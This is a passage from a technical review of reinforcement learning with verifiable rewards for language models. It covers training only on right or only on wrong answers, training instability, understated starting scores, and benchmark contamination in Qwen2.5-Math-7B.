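A peak score shows what a self-generated reward can achieve if training stops at the right moment, but finding that moment normally requires knowing the right answers. Gao and colleagues' peak scores and Agarwal and colleagues' early-stopped runs are therefore good evidence that a model had unused ability, but not that it can do without a correctness signal.

Stopping both runs when the self-rewarded run's score peaks also leaves out later gains from the correctness reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the majority-voting run on DAPO peaked at 75% of the correctness run's final score. That peak was about twice the starting score, so majority voting achieved only about 60% of the correctness reward's gain. A fair comparison should continue both runs well past the peak and report scores at steps chosen in advance.

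Early stopping may need few labels. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at nearly the same step on every test, and 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough to find that step.

But someone with 174 labeled problems could also train on them directly. Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight problems with the correctness reward, and raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 29.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by 10.8 before the training reward levelled off. They drew the eight at random from problems of suitable difficulty, which they had used more labels to identify.

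## Training only on right answers or only on wrong answers

A control reward replaces the correctness check. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, kept the check but trained the model only on its right answers in one run and only on its wrong answers in another. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, learning from wrong answers alone improved the model nearly as much as GRPO did.

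### The objective in two parts

Zhu and colleagues give each right response a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, the expected reward on a problem is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\pi(y)\;-\;\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi(y)$$

Positive-only training tries to raise the first sum, and negative-only training tries to lower the second.

On paper these goals are identical. Every response is either right or wrong, so the two sums add up to 1, and raising one by some amount lowers the other by the same amount. The runs differ because training has to work from a few sampled responses. If the model already solves a problem every time, negative-only training leaves it alone, while positive-only training continues to reward whichever right responses happen to turn up, at the expense of other right ones. If the model never solves a problem, positive-only training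 does nothing, while negative-only training continues to push the model away from whatever it has just written. (GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards, so Zhu and colleagues switched off the normalization of advantages for the one-sided runs.)

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with 8 rollouts per problem, and ran PPO and GRPO for comparison. The comparison slightly favors the one-sided runs, which had no KL penalty because they did better without it, while PPO and GRPO kept a small one.

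### Scores with one attempt and with many

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 256 sampled answers per problem:

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
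| Positive-only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Negative-only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Weighted mix | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

With one attempt on MATH, negative-only training gained 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO and 10.9 for positive-only training. Positive-only training also made the model's answers less varied, and with four or more attempts, the model did worse than it had before training.

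Training only on wrong answers made single answers more reliable without losing problems that the base model could already solve with many attempts, but there is little evidence that it solved new ones. At 256 attempts, it tied with the base model on MATH and AMC and led by two problems out of 30 on AIME 2025. The abstract, however, describes it as improving on the base model for every number of attempts.

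The weighted mix trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the right-answer term by 0.1. *AGPO* (2026) restates this as a reward of +0.1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one. The mix had the best or joint-best score on MATH for up to 64 attempts, and on AIME 2025 for every number of attempts except one.

Qwen3-4B is a more direct test of elicitation. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Its pass@1 on MATH reached 94.0% with negative-only training and 93.9% with GRPO. The untrained model scored 94.5% with thinking turned on, so both methods mostly recovered an ability it already had. Positive-only training did not recover this ability, and it lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC.

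### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain these results with the gradient for a single token. Suppose the model samples token $y$ as part of a wrong response. Negative-only training then changes the logits $z$ as follows:

$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_v\,\pi_y \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

Training only on wrong answers lowers the sampled token's logit and raises all the others, especially those of tokens to which the model already gave high probability. Training only on right answers reverses these changes, so it also lowers the logits of alternatives that would have led to a right answer.

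As an idealized case, treat whole solution paths as if they were tokens. The model takes right path A with probability 0.3, right path B with probability 0.1, and a wrong path with probability 0.6. Suppose that an update changes one path and the others keep their relative proportions:

| Path | Before | Penalize the wrong path | Reward only path A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
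| B (right) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Path A ends at 0.60 either way, but path B doubles under the penalty and shrinks by almost half under the reward.

The proportions are a simplification. Under the logit formulas, one step large enough to cut the wrong path's probability to 0.2 would leave path A at 0.67 and path B at 0.13, so the more likely path gets more than a proportional share. Path B would also be rewarded whenever the model sampled it, but 8 rollouts miss a path with a probability of 0.1 about 43% of the time, and they miss path B more often as it becomes rarer.

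The factor $1-\pi_y$ also limits the damage that penalties do to ordinary language. Most tokens in a wrong solution are harmless, and the model gives many of them a probability close to 1. The product $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.25 for one with a probability of 0.5. The penalty therefore mainly affects tokens where the model also gave substantial probability to alternatives.

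Negative-only training still needs a checker to identify which responses to penalize, and identifying all the wrong answers also identifies the right ones. Its success, unlike a gain from random rewards, is therefore not evidence that training can work without a correctness signal. But a penalty gives the model no example of a better solution, so that solution has to come from the model's own prior. The result therefore supports the view that RLVR elicits existing abilities, at least for these models on these problems.

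### Tasks the model can hardly do

If negative-only training relies on the prior, it should fail where the prior is poor. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on either mathematics or SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. To train on only right or only wrong responses, they masked out the others.

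| Model and test | Before | Positive-only | Negative-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 24.8% | 1.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |

Negative-only training achieved 92% of the full gain on mathematics for Qwen and 72% for Llama. It produced no gain on the logic puzzles, where positive-only training achieved well over half of the full gain for both models.

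The gradient argument predicts this. Suppose the right answer to a puzzle has a probability of 1%, and the model samples a particular wrong answer that has a probability of 20%. Halving the wrong answer's probability and dividing the difference among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities raises the right answer only to about 1.1%, because nearly all of the difference goes to other wrong answers. Positive-only training can reinforce the right answer directly if the model samples it even once.

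Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when a model is already good at the task. However, it also helped Llama on mathematics, which they count as a poor match between model and task. The more important difference may be Llama's starting score, which was 32.5% on MATH-500 and below 1% on SynLogic. A model probably doesn't need to be strong at a task to learn from penalties, as long as right answers are among its likely alternatives.

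### Other models trained on mathematics

In a replication with three models, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that even on mathematics the result depends on the model. They trained on the DAPO problems, which are harder than MATH, for 300 steps:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either half alone, but less than with both. Negative-only training merely matched full training on pass@32.
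- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already fine-tuned on long worked solutions, got worse with either half alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base produced garbled text under negative-only training. Under positive-only training its reward dropped sharply and later recovered, but by then the model was guessing answers without any working.

Zhu and colleagues' strongest claim therefore seems to hold for a narrow set of models. The two experiments also differ in how long they reuse old rollouts, since Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 updates and Zhu and colleagues into four. By the last update, Tang and colleagues' model had changed more since generating the responses. This could have made their runs on only right or only wrong answers less stable, though neither team isolated the effect.

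Tang and colleagues also counted short word sequences in the models' responses. Positive-only training produced the most sequences that had already appeared in right responses, and negative-only training produced the most that had never appeared before. They interpret the first result as sharpening and the second as discovery. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so a high count of them could come from new lines of reasoning or from nonsense.

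### Weighting the two halves

Most later work keeps both halves and changes their relative weight. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues tried several weightings and found that the ratio between the halves mattered more than their absolute size. Giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on their validation tests. Zhu and colleagues had used a more extreme ratio of 0.1, and their weighted mix also did well in Tang and colleagues' comparison. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, GPQA and LiveCodeBench:

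| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted mix | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5% | 44.1% | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 63.4% |

The weighted mix beat DAPO even on the two models that negative-only training had harmed, so a small positive signal seems enough to prevent the damage. A3PO, Tang and colleagues' own method, gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right responses and to likely tokens in wrong ones. All these scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the same five tests, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

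In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning from wrong responses helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B only because it keeps the model's entropy high. In one run, they divided the advantages of right responses by 10. In another, they used ordinary GRPO with an entropy bonus, tuned so that the entropy nearly matched that of the first run.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@16 |
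|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5% | 90.3% |
| GRPO, right responses weighted at a tenth | 77.2% | 92.8% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 75.8% | 88.4% |

The entropy bonus made the model repeat itself and lowered both scores. It flattens the whole distribution, including implausible tokens, whereas a penalty for wrong answers moves probability to alternatives the model already favors. In Wu and colleagues' logic runs, negative-only training also kept entropy high without improving accuracy.

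The balance between training on good and poor responses also matters outside mathematics. *EAPO* (2026) varied the weight on each in open-ended question answering, where training on either alone impaired performance. More weight on poor responses led to longer answers and more exploration, while the weight on good responses mainly affected how steadily training converged.

### Instability

Zhu and colleagues report that negative-only training lowers performance if it continues for hundreds of updates, and that their weighted mix avoids this. But a small positive weight does not always keep training stable. Yu and colleagues did two runs with identical settings and right responses at a tenth of the usual weight. One remained fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78, with the number of training problems that had no right rollout rising to more than 110.

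They blame confident wrong answers. If $C$ is the sum of the advantages in a group, their formula changes the logit of a sampled response with advantage $A$ and probability $\pi$ by an amount proportional to

$$A - C\pi$$

In ordinary GRPO, $C$ is zero. When 3 of 8 rollouts are right and the right ones are given a tenth of their usual weight, $C$ is about −3.49 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.77. The formula then raises the logit of any wrong response with a probability above 0.22, even though the model is supposed to learn to avoid it.

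This explanation is incomplete because the formula assumes that all 8 rollouts are different. A response with a probability above 0.22 would usually appear more than once, and each appearance adds another penalty. Its logit would still fall on average, so confident errors can grow this way only when the sample contains few copies of them.

Old samples are another possible cause. *RIFT* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning on a fixed set of responses, shows that a penalty on the logarithm of a response's probability $\pi$ has a gradient with respect to $\pi$ that is proportional to $1/\pi$. This factor is 100 at a probability of 0.01 and 10,000 at 0.0001, so updates can become larger as the model suppresses an error. Fresh sampling partly protects against this because a model rarely generates responses it has already suppressed. In a toy simulation with old data, *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*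 (2026) found that stronger negative feedback first outperformed positive-only training and then caused collapse. Limiting updates from samples far from the model's current behavior prevented the collapse, but removing updates from nearby samples hardly helped.

RLVR systems often use one program to generate responses and another to train on them, and the two compute slightly different token probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that learning from wrong responses worsened this mismatch, and that giving those responses more weight worsened it further.

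Instability also affects programming tasks. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. When training emphasized wrong answers, the models improved quickly, but their reward later declined and they solved fewer problems when given 100 attempts at each. The change in their output layer's weights also stayed concentrated in a single direction, whereas it gradually spread beyond one direction when training balanced right and wrong answers or favored right ones.

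Decugis and colleagues' explanation is that failed programs have little in common, so the training effects specific to each program cancel out and leave a shared push against non-code tokens. If so, some of the fast early gain may come from learning to produce the expected kind of output, much as a format reward teaches a model to box its answers.

These teams all recommend changing the balance during training, but they disagree about the order. Tang and colleagues start with extra weight on selected tokens and remove it by step 200. Yu and colleagues reduce the weight of right answers at first and restore it as the model's success rate rises. On MATH, this change alone raised GRPO's pass@1 by 1.1 points and its pass@256 by 2.0. Decugis and colleagues advise starting with a balance and putting more weight on failures late in training. They trained models to program, and those models had already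 been trained on long reasoning, so the best order may depend on the task and on what the model can do at the start.

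## Starting scores and leaked test problems

A gain depends on the starting score as much as the final one, so if researchers measure the untrained model badly, training can appear to work when it only corrects the measurement. A gain can also mislead if the test problems were in the pretraining data, because training may then draw out memorized answers. Both problems affect Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used for most of the surprising results.

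### Corrected starting scores

In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's starting scores with Qwen's official scores or with those in *Sober Reasoning*, a standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than these sources, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the untrained model when the latter was measured properly. Better prompts and sampling settings could therefore have produced the same improvement without any training.

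For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Chandak and colleagues use a starting score of 64.3%, taken from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The papers on two other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report similar scores of 64.8% and 63.6%. The table uses the 64.3% score to correct several results on this model. Some of these results are from the seven papers, which include those by Shao and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, and the other rows extend the correction to work outside the seven.

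| Experiment | Reward | Reported start | Final score | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Correctness | 49.4% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| | Majority-vote | 49.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| | Incorrect-label | 49.4% | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| | Random | 49.4% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| | Format | 49.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Correctness (RLOO) | 43.8% | 73.0% | 29.2 | 8.7 |
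| | Token entropy | 43.8% | 70.8% | 27.0 | 6.5 |
| Baichuan team | Format | 50.8% | 72.8% | 22.0 | 8.5 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Majority-vote | 46.7% | 83.4% | 36.7 | 19.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Entropy, one problem | 53.0% | 78.8% | 25.8 | 14.5 |

The gain from the format reward in the first experiment disappears, and the gain from token entropy shrinks by about three quarters. The majority-vote gains also shrink but remain substantial.

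Correcting the starting score takes the same number of points off every gain within an experiment, because all runs start from the same model. The difference between two rewards therefore stays the same in points, but smaller gains lose proportionally more. Random rewards achieved 74% of the correctness reward's gain with the original starting score and 46% with the corrected one.

The last column may understate the gains, though, because it compares an untrained model's score in one evaluation with trained models' scores in others. If the better evaluation also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the gains would be as large as the papers reported. Chandak and colleagues could not test this because the trained models were not public. They ask researchers to publish their models and the models' individual responses.

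Trained models probably have less to gain from a better evaluation because they already give readable answers. The Baichuan team's results support this. With sampled answers instead of greedy decoding, training with its format reward raised the score by 8.4 points, close to the corrected figure of 8.5.

According to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique, RENT, one of the confidence papers, had a low starting score on GSM8K because the model couldn't follow the benchmark's original answer format. When asked to box its answers, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one. In Intuitor, another confidence paper, the trained models also did not beat the official scores of their untrained versions.

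Those official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while Intuitor's models were given none. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. That seems right for claims about reasoning, but it matters less for Zhao and colleagues' comparison of self-certainty and correctness as rewards, because both runs started from the same model and used the same prompts.

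### What changes a starting score

The prompt template has the largest effect on Qwen's base models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the official chat template lowered the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 to 28 points, but changed the scores of the instruction-tuned models by less than 5 points. This makes sense because instruction tuning uses the template, whereas base models learn mostly from text without it.

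Training with the template can then recover the lost points. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template, which Liu and colleagues measured at 69.0%. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, the run with format rewards finished below that score, and the run with random rewards finished less than 2 points above it.

In Shao and colleagues' prompt tests, even meaningless Latin placeholder text raised the model's score by almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The text contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems. Perhaps the placeholder makes it respond in a different style than the usual prompt does.

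Sampling settings also affect the starting score. With greedy decoding, a model can get stuck repeating itself. A low length limit can cut answers off, and a high temperature makes errors in long calculations more likely. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to present its answer and when to stop, which is especially useful for a base model.

Shao and colleagues partly answer the criticism. Their 49.4% score comes from Qwen's official prompt, the default in the training software they followed, so they did not choose an unusual prompt that lowers the score. They also report that their findings on code reasoning hold across prompts, although the starting score varies. This is a fair defense of the measurement, but it doesn't show that random or format rewards achieve more than a better prompt would.

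### Completing problems from memory

Prompts can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B had so much unused ability on these particular tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the model had already seen many of the problems. To test this, the team gave models the first part of each problem and let them continue.

One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

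The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

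Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems when only the last fifth was missing, so a model can guess some short endings, but it is very unlikely to guess two fifths of a problem word for word more than half the time. The sharp drop on the 2025 tests also suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the older problems from memory.

The model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the model scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. A right answer does not prove that the model remembered the answer, because it could have recalled the rest of the question and then worked out the solution. Its responses often contained coherent reasoning or Python code.

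Shao and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems are changed. A model that only recalled stored answers would get the altered problems wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorized both the method for a type of problem and the text of particular examples, and a control reward could then strengthen either.

### Rewards on generated arithmetic

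If Qwen responds to random rewards because it is good at mathematics, the rewards should also help on problems it has never seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this with RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that a program generates from integers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on problems with 5 and 10 calculation steps, each time using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing.

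Many answers are long decimals, so an ordinary correctness reward would almost always be 0. The team therefore gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the right answer $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 6,490.42, an answer off by 0.5 gets about 0.75, and one off by 10 still gets almost 0.5.

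With this reward the model improved steadily, and its average reward exceeded the best reward the untrained model got in 16 attempts. Random rewards and wrong labels taken from the model's own majority answers gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the 10-step problems. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model's performance.

The team concludes that leaked problems, not mathematical strength, explain the gains from control rewards on MATH-500. The experiment is good evidence that a correctness signal can teach Qwen something that random rewards can't. But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in content as well as novelty. Its long decimal arithmetic tests accurate calculation, and switching to Python code that the model cannot run may not help much with that. Control rewards work by bringing out unused ability, and the model may have had little of it on these problems.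 New competition problems written in words would be a fairer test of the leakage explanation.

The team also proposes clipping as an explanation. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token's probability would have to rise from 0.85 to above 1.02 before clipping stopped its increase, which is impossible. For a token at 0.5, clipping takes effect outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Random rewards could therefore strengthen tokens that were already very probable, including those of memorized answers. Chen and colleagues dispute that this bias is large enough to improve a model by itself. Even if it is, it would strengthen any confident habit, whether or not the habit comes from leaked problems.

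As further evidence of memorization, the team compared the wording of responses before and after training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap on MATH-500 was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correctness rewards. On 10-step arithmetic, it was 0.25 and 0.19, respectively. This is weak evidence, because two attempts at a long decimal calculation will share few word sequences anyway.

### A memory shortcut inside the model

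Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with control rewards. They began with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a problem $x$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

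As Qwen trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity on the right answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose, and on LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the model strengthening a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer while getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

They then traced the shortcut to particular layers by restoring the original weights in parts of layers 18 to 20 and leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems, and from 88% to 72% on a similar set from Minerva Math. Accuracy on problems outside these sets hardly changed, and on LiveMathBench it stayed at 70%.

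These results depend on what counts as leaked. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. But a model can also start getting a problem right because it finishes its response or boxes its answer, so the group must include gains unrelated to memory. The untrained model also scored 78% on the MATH-500 set in the layer experiment, which is hard to reconcile with choosing problems it had got wrong. Some of these problems may have counted as wrong only because of the evaluation settings.

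Minerva Math is another reason for doubt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete only one of the 272. Yan and colleagues still treat the benchmark as contaminated, partly because scores on it rose so much. If the completion test is accurate, large gains are possible without leaked problems.

A more selective experiment shows roughly how much the shortcut matters. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the supposed memory signal in layer 19. When the signal was strong, they halved the activity of 50 related neurons. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model solved only after training, the classifier flagged 79, and the intervention made the model fail on 19. The classifier flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

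The intervention therefore removed about 15% of the gained problems. The shortcut could account for more of the gain than this, since halving the activity of a few neurons may not block it completely, or for less, if the same neurons help with ordinary reasoning on these problems. The experiment does not show that most of the gain came from memory.

### Right answers among the wrong labels

Correct answers can also leak into the training rewards. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the labels that Shao and colleagues had used for their incorrect-label reward and found that 8 of 20 randomly sampled labels, all supposedly wrong, were correct.

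To clean the full set, the researchers had the language model GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker and a second model then compared these answers with the labels. The researchers checked 100 of the final decisions by hand and found no errors. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the cleaned set scored 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on MATH-500, AIME and AMC than when trained with correct labels, and no better than with a format reward. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. So the correctness signal matters even for a model that is unusually easy to improve with control rewards.

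Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings on incorrect labels invalid. That is too strong if it means that wrong labels can't raise a score, because they raised scores about as much as a format reward, which only checks that the answer is in a box. But their result does undermine the idea that a wrong answer is useful because the working before it is mostly sound. If that were important, wrong labels should have beaten the format reward.

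Zhu and Kang also tried random integers as labels, and the model's scores ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where they started. A random integer that happens to match a rollout rewards an irrelevant answer, whereas a coin flip favors no particular answer.

Wrong labels also reduce performance in models other than Qwen and on tasks other than mathematics. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples for writing database queries and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

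### How much leakage can explain

Several results are hard to explain by leaked test problems alone. Control rewards raise scores on some newly generated problems, and entropy minimization improved a model that Gao and colleagues had pretrained on decontaminated data. The Baichuan team's format reward also worked on tests the team considers free of leaks. Yan and colleagues found small gains on LiveMathBench, and these came on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute the gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

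Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation because random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. But this evidence isn't fully independent, because QwQ comes from the Qwen team and the Llama model had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which could have included benchmark problems. Testing how well these two models complete MATH-500 problems would help settle whether contamination explains their gains.

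Another mechanism does not require leaked data. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave several algorithms a choice between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO reinforced whichever action the starting model was already more likely to take, while a standard algorithm showed no such bias. For a language model, that action could be recalling an answer, writing Python or boxing a result. Recalling leaked answers would then be one of several behaviors that GRPO can strengthen with uninformative rewards.

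The AIME results suggest a larger role for leakage than the 15% from Yan and colleagues' intervention. Format, random and incorrect-label rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points on AIME 2024 but by at most 4.5 on AIME 2025. If the two years were equally difficult and leakage caused the whole difference in gains, leakage would explain more than half of the gain on AIME 2024. This estimate is very uncertain, and the newer problems may differ in style or difficulty.

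Leakage is probably a major reason why control rewards work so well for Qwen on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, but not the only one. It can also raise scores on these tests after training with correctness rewards, since a model can recall an answer under either reward. This makes the two kinds of training look more alike than they would on new problems.

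## Models and tasks on which correctness rewards do better

Wu and colleagues tested control rewards on tasks that the models had never seen, where these rewards should fail if they only help models recall leaked problems. They conclude that leakage matters less than whether the model is already good at the task. They also found that negative-only training fails on unfamiliar logic puzzles.

### How well a model suits a task

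Wu and colleagues judged how well a task suits a model by the model's pass@k before training, which is high when at least one of several sampled answers is usually right. They set no cutoff, so their classification depends partly on judgment. They count mathematics as a good fit for Qwen2.5-7B but a poor one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the SynLogic puzzles as a poor fit for both.

The most useful tasks are the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Wu and colleagues consider both parts a good fit for both models. They found no sign of leakage, as neither model ever completed a question word for word when given 40%, 60% or 80% of it.

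They trained each model for 300 steps, on DeepScaleR for the mathematics tests and on SynLogic's easier puzzles for the others. All scores are percentages:

| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, Counterfactual | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correctness | 71.0 | 82.4 | 79.6 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
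| Majority-vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 16.3 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| Low entropy | 70.8 | 67.2 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 0.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 30.8 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect-label | 57.0 | 60.8 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Format | 55.3 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |

Every control raised both models' scores on Operation, and leaked problems can't explain that. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, the correctness reward raised Qwen's score by 41.1 points, while the best control raised it by 8.7.

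Counterfactual fits the pattern less well. It is supposed to suit Qwen, yet the correctness reward gained 62.4 points on it and the best control gained only 13.6. Qwen started at 17.2%, so it sometimes answered correctly but usually did not. A correctness reward can pick out right answers even when they are uncommon, whereas a control that sharpens the model's distribution works only if they are already common. A high pass@k may therefore be better evidence that correctness training will work than that a control will match it.

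Llama on mathematics is an exception. Despite the poor fit, majority voting gained 5.2 points and low entropy 5.8, nearly as much as the 6.1 from the correctness reward. But that reward gained so little here that nearly matching it is weak evidence for the other two.

The experiment also complicates the explanation based on code. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, the random reward was the only one that didn't clearly help Qwen2.5-7B, which is more accurate in words than in code. Here the model gained 16.7 points on MATH-500 with the random reward, although the share of its responses with code rose from 89.1% to 94.2%. Under the correctness reward, that share fell to 12.4%. Llama wrote no code on Operation before or after training with random, format or incorrect-label rewards, so these controls can work without any change in the use of code.

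Test-time training with majority votes gave similar results. After 30 steps on the test problems, Operation scores rose by 28.4 points for Qwen and 23.2 for Llama, while SynLogic scores rose by 0.3 points at most. Llama's mathematics score rose by 8.7 points, again more than its poor fit would suggest.

The results of training on a single problem with the correctness reward also depended on the model's starting ability. One mathematics problem raised Qwen to 58.7% or 65.2% on MATH-500, depending on the problem, but lowered Llama's score by about 2 points. Both models quickly learned a logic puzzle they had initially solved in as few as 1 of 16 attempts, but a model learned nothing from a puzzle it never solved. Learning a puzzle also improved the models on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

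### One model at different ages

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their fit to a task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fit. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this problem by training OLMo-2-7B from different starting points. Its developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused text.

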